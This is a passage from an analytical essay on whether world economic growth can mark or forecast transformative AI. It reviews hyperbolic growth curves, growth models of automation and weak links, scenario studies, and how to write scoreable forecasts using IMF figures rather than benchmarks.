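Other researchers have described the same record with one continuous curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper on world population in *Science*. They began by pointing out something odd about exponential growth. If two peoples each grow by 1% a year, together they also grow by 1%, whether or not they ever meet. Real people do meet, and they compete for land and copy each other's inventions. If copying matters more than competition, a larger population should grow faster. One way to write this is

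dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where *y* is the size of the population or economy, *t* is time, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. Dividing both sides by *y* gives a growth rate of s·y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the rate rises with size, which is *hyperbolic growth*. The solution is then

y = [s·B·(E − t)]^(−1/B)

where E is a fixed date that depends on the starting size. As *t* approaches E, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero and *y* goes to infinity. The case B = 1 shows why. Output doubles each time the remaining time halves, so if the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, however fast it is.

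Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that E was Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the exact day as a joke. When that day passed, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968, eight years after the paper, and has since fallen by half.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation and a proper statistical test. More people make more discoveries, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. These discoveries improve technology, which increases food production. As long as most people live near subsistence, the extra food supports a larger population, which makes still more discoveries. Using population estimates from one million BC to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty)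 of 0.11.

Roodman applied the idea to output and added chance. He completed his paper in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a steady loss or gain, such as the wearing out of machines. A plague in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow in the next, so the effects of shocks build up over time. Earlier researchers had added a separate error to each observation, which misses this. Roodman instead looked for the values that made the whole series most probable, judging each observation by the one before it.

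His preferred estimate of B, based on data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. In the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

To see how well the model fits, Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. He called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but joked that this was worth little.

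He then tried a harder test, predicting each observation from only the data before it. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All the values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles, so it misses both the suddenness of the industrial revolution and the slowness of recent growth.

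The fit also depends on which measure Roodman uses and when the data series starts. When he applied the equation to income per person, the median simulation reached infinity by 6600 BCE. When he started the output series at one million BCE, the model implied a 98% chance that humanity's economy would never take off.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) fits the same kind of curve to population and economic output but arrives at a different end date, 2052.

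| Fit | Series | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 2,000 years | 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson, for comparison with his modes | Output since 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman, data to 2000 | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2031 |
| Roodman, data to 2000, DeLong's figures | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2022 |
| Roodman, data to 2019 | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
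| Roodman, data to 2019 | Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Adding 19 years of data made Roodman's end date for output 16 years later, so the date was moving away almost as fast as time passed.

### A worked example

With B = 0.55 and no random shocks or steady loss in the equation, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, output has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.55), or about 66.

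The solution also gives the time left before the end date. Since the growth rate *g* equals s·y^B, substituting the solution for *y* gives g = 1/[B·(E − t)], and therefore

time left = 1/(B·g)

If growth today is 3%, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. (These are instantaneous rates. One of 30% would add 35% in a year if it stayed constant.)

| Growth rate | Output, as a multiple of today's | Years from now | Years left |
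|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0 | 61 |
| 6% | 3.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 12% | 12 | 45 | 15 |
| 24% | 44 | 53 | 8 |
| 30% | 66 | 55 | 6 |

Half the time is gone before growth has even doubled. Starting from 2026, growth reaches 30% around 2080 and output becomes infinite around 2087.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* does a similar calculation with DeLong's data. It finds that doubling the economy multiplies the yearly increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, so B is between 0.5 and 0.75. Starting from 1% growth, it estimates that output would become infinite in about 200 years, which matches the formula for B = 0.5.

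Roodman's date of 2047 is 40 years earlier than 2087, although the value of B is the same, because the fitted curve calculates growth from the size of the economy alone and ignores how fast the economy has been growing lately. Actual growth was around 3% a year, but the curve implies 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019, 28 years before the end date, and 8.7% in 2026, 21 years before it.

His data ended in 2019. On a curve that ends in 2047, output should have risen by about 69% between then and 2026, but seven years of growth at 3% add up to 23%.

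### Extrapolating beyond the data

Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat an infinity in a formula as a sign that the system is about to change regime, as water does when it boils. Roodman agrees that some factor his equation leaves out must become important before output reaches infinity. For example, new ideas take time to spread, but in his equation they spread instantly. Such a factor would keep output finite, though output could still become enormous.

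Natural resources might matter more. Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs, including a stock of resources that renews itself slowly and shrinks as production grows. Output took off, as in his other simulations, but fell to zero when the resources ran out. He doubts that this is realistic, since people would change their behaviour as resources became scarce. Still, he concludes that hyperbolic growth is best seen as a sign of instability, which could end in a boom or a collapse.

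In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek objects to the extrapolation itself. He compares it to extrapolating the size of living things. Organisms were single cells for billions of years before multicellular life appeared, and eventually dinosaurs. Someone fitting a curve to this record might have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon. The maximum size grew faster and faster for a time, but no law required it to keep growing.

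Korinek also thinks that several unrelated processes may have produced what looks like a single trend. He would give some weight to steady growth continuing, some to acceleration, and a significant amount to neither. Davidson accepted the point and changed his report to make clear that all the available growth models might leave out something important.

### One trend or a single break

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed, and found that the best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued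 an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

Garfinkel mainly disputes the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Kremer's estimate of B was close to 1, but Roodman's is only about half as large, and any B above zero makes growth accelerate towards an end date. Evidence against B = 1 is therefore not enough to refute Roodman's curve, though Garfinkel's doubts about the data apply to it too.

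Roodman tested how much errors in the data would matter, using published margins of uncertainty that fall from 100% for 10,000 BCE to 75% for the year 1 and 1% today. Scaling the whole series up in line with these margins moved the end date to 2043, and scaling it down moved the date to 2050. The result therefore changes little if the early figures are all too high or all too low, but errors in only some of them may matter more. For example, growth seems to have been faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but that difference could disappear if the population estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5.

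A reader who made this last point in a comment on Garfinkel's post still defended continuous acceleration. He argued that discarding the figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes evidence on both sides. The data since 1500 are better, and three steady growth modes fit them badly. Each of Hanson's growth-mode models also has eight adjustable numbers, compared with four in Roodman's equation, and a formula with twice as many should fit better even if it is wrong.

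Garfinkel's one-off transition is harder to reject than Hanson's modes because it does not require steady growth before or after the transition. In the data since 1500, a transition that lasted several centuries would look much like continuous acceleration. Telling the two apart would require good figures from before 1500, which nobody has. Roodman's own harder test gives Garfinkel some support, since growth in the 19th century was well above what the model predicted from earlier data.

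### Steady growth since 1900

Hyperbolic growth fits the best-measured part of the record worst. World output grew about 3% a year between 1900 and 2019, or roughly 34-fold in total. With B = 0.55, an economy 34 times as large should grow seven times as fast, or about 20% a year. Instead, growth sped up until the mid-20th century and then slowed. AI Impacts notes that the acceleration has reversed over the past 50 years.

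Roodman replies that economists have never explained steady growth very well. Robert Solow, who helped create the standard model of the 1950s, assumed that technology improves at a constant rate and left the causes for later research. Roodman finds that if richer societies in this kind of model can invest more in technology and every other input, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate, but instead speeds up or dies away.

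Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. This counts against some economists' suggestion that steady population growth keeps economic growth steady. Roodman therefore thinks that the last century or two could be a pause in a longer acceleration. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment.

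This is a fair point about theory, but it does little to support the date, because an unexplained pause can last any length of time.

Davidson's explanation, which Korinek discusses in his review, is more specific. The feedback that drove past acceleration depended on extra output leading to extra people, which no longer happens. As countries grew richer, people began to have fewer children, and the world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. On this account, the old models described the past well enough but stopped working when one of their assumptions failed. They might apply again if AI could do the work of people, since output could then be used to make more AI.

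Korinek thinks this puts too much weight on population. He prefers to say that some fundamental relationship in the economy changed around the industrial revolution. Under either explanation, forecasters can't simply extend the old curve across the last hundred years.

### Productivity growth by fixed steps

Recent work on productivity casts doubt even on steady exponential growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, study *total factor productivity*, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They find that it grows by a fixed amount each year, rather than by a fixed percentage, as economists usually assume.

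If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That increase was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. A fixed yearly increase would by itself produce this slowdown, which economists have long puzzled over.

In a simple test, they fitted both versions to data from 1947–1983 and predicted the years up to 2019. The exponential version's predictions were much too high, while the additive version's were close. They then made ten-year forecasts throughout 1890–2022 and scored each version by the probability it had given to what happened. By the end, almost all the weight was on additive growth, even when they started out strongly favouring the exponential version. Additive growth also did better in most of the 23 countries they studied, where the exponential version's ten-year forecast errors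 were 30% to 60% larger.

In the notation of the hyperbolic equation, a fixed step means that dy/dt doesn't depend on *y*, so B is −1. Exponential growth has a B of 0, and Roodman's estimate for world output is 0.55. The estimates of −1 and 0.55 describe different things, because the first is for productivity in single countries since the late 19th century and the second is for the output of the whole world over 12,000 years. Output also grows when there are more workers and machines.

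Roodman had already considered the possibility that new ideas become harder to find. In his example with several inputs, an exponent measures how each advance in technology affects the next, and it is negative if progress becomes harder. He estimates it at about −3 from American data on research spending. Growth can still explode at any value above −9, because a larger economy can spend more on research and on everything else. Ideas becoming harder to find therefore need not prevent explosive growth, but this result holds only for an economy in which output also increases the population, as it did in the past.

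The size of the step can also change. Around 1930 the yearly gain in American productivity more than tripled, from about 0.02 to about 0.07 (with productivity in 1890 set at 1). Even an accurate description of productivity up to 1929 would not have predicted this increase, and Jones and colleagues say that neither version could have forecast it. They find that the steps get larger during industrial revolutions.

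### A precedent without a date

On Davidson's explanation, models of explosive growth can be trusted only once output can again increase the supply of workers, which AI would make possible. The models would therefore apply only after something close to transformative AI exists, and couldn't predict when it will arrive. Davidson raised this with Korinek, who agreed. Korinek wrote that getting a date from growth statistics would require finding a slow background process in which technology had been getting steadily better at replacing labour for the past two centuries. He saw no clear sign of one in the data.

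The long record is more useful against the common objection that forecasts of transformative AI should meet a very high burden of proof because they predict a break from constant growth. Karnofsky responds in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that growth has been far from constant over the long run. He argues that another acceleration is plausible whether growth accelerated smoothly or moved from one mode to another. He grants that his case would be somewhat weaker if history were a series of growth modes, since there is no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern.

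Even a one-off transition, as Garfinkel describes it, is a precedent for a large rise in growth. On the figures Davidson cites, the growth rate rose about tenfold between 1400 and the early 20th century, and the evidence for the later part of that rise is good. This is a reasonable basis for rejecting the idea that growth must stay near 3%, but forecasting whether the next acceleration is 10 or 200 years away requires evidence about AI itself.

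## Why economists expect advanced AI to raise growth, and how far the theory goes

A jump in world economic growth can mark the arrival of transformative AI only if such AI would cause one. We can't test this against history, because no past economy had machines that could do most of the work people do. The case therefore rests on growth theory, the part of economics that tries to explain why output rises. Many growth models predict very fast growth once AI can replace workers. Their predictions differ for the period when people still have to do some of the work, and this difference matters a great deal for a definition that requires a tenfold rise.

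### Machines, workers and ideas

Economists describe an economy by a *production function*, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital owners' share of income, which has stayed at roughly one third in rich countries.

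The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this in their survey of the theory, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by imagining a second earth, which would double the number of workers and machines and presumably double output. Doubling only the machines multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of about 26%, because the same workers have to run them all. Investment in machines therefore can't sustain growth by itself.

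Ideas work differently because people on both earths could use the same ones, so output would double even if nobody invented anything new. If the larger population also made more discoveries, output would more than double, which economists call *increasing returns*.

For most of history, higher output led to more of every input to production, including people, who then had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when birth rates in the richer countries began to fall. From then on, extra output could buy machines and research but no longer led to extra people.

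Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for whether such a loop speeds up or dies away. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where K now stands for every *accumulable input*, meaning every input that people can increase by reinvesting output, and β is the combined exponent of these inputs. Technology improves according to

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

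where I is investment in research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

To understand the condition, suppose output rises by 1% and people keep reinvesting the same share of it. In time the accumulable inputs also rise by 1%, which adds β% to output. Research spending rises by 1% too, which eventually improves technology enough to add another λ/φ%. These gains are reinvested in turn, and each round is larger than the last if they add up to more than 1%. If they add up to less, the rounds shrink and the effect fades.

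Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be 0.32, an estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The table applies Erdil and Besiroglu's condition to three cases. The 20% share for land is only an illustration.

| What people can accumulate | β | λ/φ + β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.33 | 0.65 | The effect fades |
| Machines and labour, with 20% of income going to land | 0.80 | 1.12 | Growth accelerates |
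| Machines and labour, with no fixed inputs | 1.00 | 1.32 | Growth accelerates |

The top row describes rich economies since about 1880. They have kept growing because the number of researchers has kept rising, which has made up for ideas getting harder to find. If this explanation is right, economic growth should slow as population growth does, and Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible as well.

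### Labour that output can buy

AI could move the economy from the top row of the table to one of the others. If a program can do an accountant's job, a firm with more money can get more accounting done as soon as it buys more computers. In Davidson's version of the restored loop, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and so more output. The condition for accelerating growth still holds with β as low as 0.68, so land and other inputs that people can't increase could earn almost a third of all income without preventing the acceleration.

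In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek said that treating AI as labour might be tenuous and asked Davidson to state the argument more generally. He suggested asking which inputs matter for production, which of them people can accumulate, and what happens to output when those inputs grow together. If returns to them are decreasing, growth continues only when something that reinvestment doesn't increase, such as population, keeps rising. Constant returns give steady growth from reinvestment alone, and increasing returns give accelerating growth. Davidson edited his report to use this framing. It covers AI that doesn't resemble a worker, so it suits a definition of transformative AI that is meant to be neutral about design.

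Constant returns might even be enough for growth of 30%. In another calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology never improves and that the economy simply builds more machines and more AI workers. Growth then settles at a steady rate, which exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computing power and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that people save and invest. Using Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and the hardware prices of the time, they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. If an AI worker cost $50,000 it would have to save 46%, and at $150,000 it would have to save everything.

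The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as a human brain and can do any job. An AI that also needed a robot body would cost more. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their main doubts concern regulation, the pace of automation, and inputs such as energy that are hard to increase quickly.

Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30% a year, but theorists often use "explosion" differently. In Trammell and Korinek's survey, the growth rate rises without limit in a *Type I* growth explosion, and output becomes infinite at a finite date in a *Type II* explosion. They add that growth could only resemble one of these paths until land, energy or something else ran short. A model can therefore contain an explosion without meeting the tenfold definition, because growth might take centuries to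 reach 30% or hit a physical limit first. Steady growth can also meet the definition without any explosion, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

### Why the models give no date

Models of explosive growth assume that something close to transformative AI already exists, so they can't predict when it will arrive. The theory supports only the claim that AI able to replace workers would speed up growth if it were built. To predict when that will happen, forecasters have to use other methods, such as Cotra's estimates of computing power.

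Korinek thought forecasters could still learn from growth models what to look for, namely whether the economy is getting closer to increasing returns to accumulable inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since tried to measure a related trend, the spread of automation. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a method they describe as the weakest part of their results so far.

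Their estimates also suggest that automation has been essential to growth. On their main assumptions, if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have had no productivity growth since then. Existing machines would have kept improving, but better machines are of limited use if people still do most tasks by hand. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, at least 45% of the productivity growth would still have been lost.

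### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti base their objection to forecasts of explosive growth on this history. They model production as a chain of tasks that must all be done. Any tasks that people still do slowly are *weak links* that hold back the rest.

How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily people can replace one thing with another. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, and buyers raise the relative quantity they buy by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, having more of one good is no use without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. When the elasticity is below 1, a good that becomes plentiful takes a smaller share of spending, as food did when farming improved.

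Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, partly because most estimates for capital and labour are below 1. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally important tasks, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done:

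Y = 1 / (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the amount of each task. Suppose every task starts at 1, so output is also 1. Machines then become able to do unlimited amounts of 95% of the tasks, while people keep doing the other 5% exactly as before. For the automated tasks, 1/y falls to zero. For the rest it is still 1, so the average is 0.05 and output is 1/0.05, or 20. Unlimited productivity in 95% of the economy has raised output twentyfold and can raise it no further.

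The twentyfold limit assumes that no extra people take up the remaining work. If workers had been spread evenly across all the tasks, and everyone replaced by machines moved to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers. Output could then rise by a factor of 400. Some of the displaced workers would probably be bad at the remaining work, so the true limit might be between 20 and 400 times the original output.

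For other elasticities σ, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ)), where *p* is the share of spending on the tasks that machines take over. Again, this assumes that no workers move.

| What machines can do without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

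The most surprising result is in the middle row, where a machine that could do unlimited amounts of everything people now do at a desk would raise output by only 50% if σ is 0.5. The bottom row shows how much the gain in output depends on σ, which economists have estimated from an economy without advanced AI.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the weak link is checking AI's work. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, would prevent a singularity. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.5, output could still rise a hundredfold, more than all the growth since 1900, before the need for oversight stopped it.

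Even if output has an upper limit, it can grow quickly before reaching it. A twentyfold rise in output over ten years would mean growth of 35% a year, enough to pass the tenfold test. Over 30 years, the same rise would mean 10.5% a year, and over 75 years about 4%. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu make rapid automation one of their main arguments for explosive growth. The boom would end when machines had taken over everything they could, so it would not be the continuing acceleration that Cotra described. Whether it would count as transformative depends on how long growth has to stay high, which she does not specify in her definition.

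### Seventy-five years of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future by assuming that past automation trends continue. In their main calibration, people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, and machines improve at theirs 5 percentage points faster. Machines gradually take over research as well as production, so the model includes the feedback loop in which new ideas raise output and higher output leads to more ideas.

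The simulations cover three futures. In the first, people always do 3% of the tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. In the second, machines take over every task, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and output also explodes. However, output per person is almost the same in all three for about the first 75 years.

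The table shows the in-between case, which is the paper's baseline, and a variant in which AI makes research 25% more productive from the start, beyond what past automation would suggest. Both begin in 2020, with output per person growing at 1.4% a year.

| Year | Growth, baseline | Output compared with steady 1.4% growth | Growth, better research | Output compared with steady 1.4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
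| 2040 | 1.8% | 1.04 times | 2.7% | 1.22 times |
| 2060 | 2.4% | 1.19 times | 3.6% | 1.73 times |
| 2080 | 3.1% | 1.55 times | 4.9% | 3.05 times |
| 2100 | 4.3% | 2.45 times | 7.3% | 7.71 times |

A tenfold rise would mean growth of 14%, and neither version gets there this century. Jones and Tonetti explain the slowness with a simplified equation, which has the same form as the hyperbolic curve Roodman fitted to history. Their calibration gives an exponent of 0.40, compared with Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Starting from growth of 1.4%, output would become infinite after 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or about 178 years. Growth rises faster in their full simulation than in the simplified equation, which gives only 2.5% in 2100. Still, someone could accept that AI will eventually cause explosive growth and expect that nobody alive today will see it.

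The forecast mainly shows what would happen if AI continued the automation of the past 70 years, when machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. The variant with better research adds only a single improvement of 25%. If AI takes over tasks much faster than tractors and spreadsheets did, the forecast of slow acceleration could be wrong even if the elasticity of 0.5 is right. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the paper is very preliminary and that its numbers will change.

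### Assistive tools and autonomous agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, leaves weak links out of its model of production. It compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI can replace any worker or researcher, and firms can create more AI workers by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

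| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The gap between Agent World and Tool World averages 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Sytsma's assumptions mostly favour Agent World. In the model, each AI worker is between one and ten times as productive as a person, AI is safe, people accept it, and the workers it displaces cause no disruption. The model doesn't directly represent energy limits, and it uses American data to describe a single advanced economy rather than the whole world.

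Agent World's average growth is still only about three times the rate without AI. Growth is limited by the supply of AI workers, which depends on investment in computing and on how much computing power each worker needs. Sytsma lets the number of AI workers per unit of computing power vary by a factor of 1,000, and this affects the gap more than anything else in the model. In about 2% of the runs, AI workers are so few and inefficient that Tool World grows faster.

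A 20-year average also obscures how fast the economy is growing by the end. In runs where AI makes up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. On average across runs, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's in 2045, whereas a steady growth gap of 3.8 points would make it only about 2.1 times the size. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of the difference. Agent World would fail a test of tenfold growth averaged over 20 years, though some versions would pass if the test used only the final year. A definition of transformative AI based on growth therefore needs to specify the period over which growth is measured.

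### How fast machines take over

Growth can also become very fast while weak links remain, if machines take over tasks quickly enough. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, again uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti. The scenarios cover the United States up to 2030 and are not assigned probabilities.

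| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks done with AI in 2030 | Growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 2.0% |
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it takes on, and output in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI. Growth is so fast because most of that gain arrives within about two years. Faster discovery contributes almost nothing by then, since the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger. The model cannot produce a growth explosion because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. It also leaves out advances in robotics.

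Growth of 15.4% would be more than three times the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7% in 1999. But it is less than eight times the rate without AI, so it would fail a strict tenfold test. The result also shows that a large one-time gain can cause very fast growth if it happens quickly, even without the loop between output and ideas that Davidson emphasises. In that case, the fast growth is of little help in predicting growth over the following decade.

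Other recent models examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), making AI cheaper to run plays the same role as population growth in older models, because it increases the number of AI systems doing research. Making each system more capable is not enough by itself to sustain the acceleration. If people still do some research tasks and AI takes them over too slowly, those tasks eventually determine the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) adds that a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could also hold back progress. But according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), another model from the same year allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

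These results imply that the pace of automation matters at least as much as the elasticity. They also explain how published forecasts can differ so widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

Most economists are near the bottom of that range. In a survey of experts on long-run growth that Davidson used in 2021, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave this limited weight, partly because the survey hadn't mentioned advanced AI and the answers might have been different if it had. A newer study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and AI experts what would happen to the American economy if AI made extremely rapid progress by 2030. Marginal Revolution's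 *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that the economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, differences over how capable AI will become explained only about 5% of the variation in the forecasts. Respondents disagreed far more about its economic effects. Some economists note that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and others expect ageing populations and trade wars to offset part of the gain. If they are right, AI could become extremely capable by 2030 and growth would still be less than one and a half times its present rate 20 years later. Such AI might still meet Cotra's definition, which concerns the growth it could cause, but nobody could tell from the growth figures whether it did.

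## Whether the question can be settled by published figures

Forecasters also chose world output because anyone can later check their predictions against figures that somebody else has published. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes several predictions of fast growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that keeps doubling in the 2030s.

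The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected technology to move the economy into a new period of much faster growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares his predictions with American data and finds no such change. In the years it examines, real growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the COVID-19 recession. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil himself called the missing rise in productivity a puzzle.

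### Writing a forecast that people can score

Nobody can score Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's prediction, because both men say only what "could" happen, which is compatible with any outcome. To make a forecast others can score, the forecaster has to name a series of figures and its publisher, and set the rule for reading them in advance.

The publisher should be independent of the forecaster and likely to still exist when the forecast falls due. The IMF, the World Bank and the OECD all publish figures for world growth. They rely on the accounts of national statistical agencies, which often revise their estimates for years, so a careful forecaster also names the edition of the figures that will be used.

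The publisher's name alone doesn't identify the series. The IMF's October 2026 outlook gives one overview of the world economy with its usual weights and another with weights based on market exchange rates. The usual weights adjust for price differences between countries, so poorer countries count for more because many things cost less there.

The choice of weights would matter most if AI raised growth in only some countries. Suppose the rich countries produce 60% of world output at market exchange rates but 40% after the adjustment for prices. AI raises their growth to 30%, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. World growth is then

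market exchange rates: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 3% = 19.2%

adjusted for prices: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 3% = 13.8%

Someone who had predicted world growth of 15% would be right by one series and wrong by the other.

The rule also has to deal with recoveries from disasters. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures how quickly AI changes the economy by the time growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%. The five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974, so even 5% would be unusual. He excludes growth that is recovery from a disaster or war, so somebody has to judge what caused the growth. Another forecaster avoided that judgement by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 50, a year of 30% growth would bring it to only 65, below the 130 needed.

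The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow "takeoff" in a way that needs no baseline. In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects for several years before it has enormous ones. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means average growth of about 19% a year. Anyone with a table of world output could apply the rule, but only after output had doubled over one of the two periods.

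A question about transformative AI could be just as definite. For example, will the IMF's October 2041 outlook, using its usual weights, show any year up to 2040 in which world output was at least 20% above its previous peak? Once the outlook is published, two people who disagree about everything else to do with AI should give the same answer.

### Why benchmarks wear out

AI researchers more often measure progress with *benchmarks*, sets of problems for testing AI systems. These are quick to use and easy to score, but they rarely stay useful long enough for a forecast over decades.

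SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of programming problems. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model's score might therefore be too high because the model remembered solutions, or too low because the tests were faulty.

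Even a benchmark without these faults stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly everything in it. Researchers then write a harder one, but no one can infer from a score on the new benchmark how a score on the old one would have changed. A forecaster in 2020 could not have named the benchmarks that developers now use, but could have chosen the IMF's growth figure for 2026 as a measure. World output also has no fixed maximum, and a model can't raise it by memorising test answers.

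### Used wherever it would be profitable

Cotra's definition gives up much of this advantage. Its tenfold rise in growth would happen if people used the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable", as Kokotajlo quotes it. In her 2020 report, she worked out that under this definition, if someone developed transformative AI in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. Growth of 20% a year is enough for that, since 1.2^4 is about 2.07. Published figures could easily show whether output had doubled, but they would test her forecast only if people had used the AI as she assumed.

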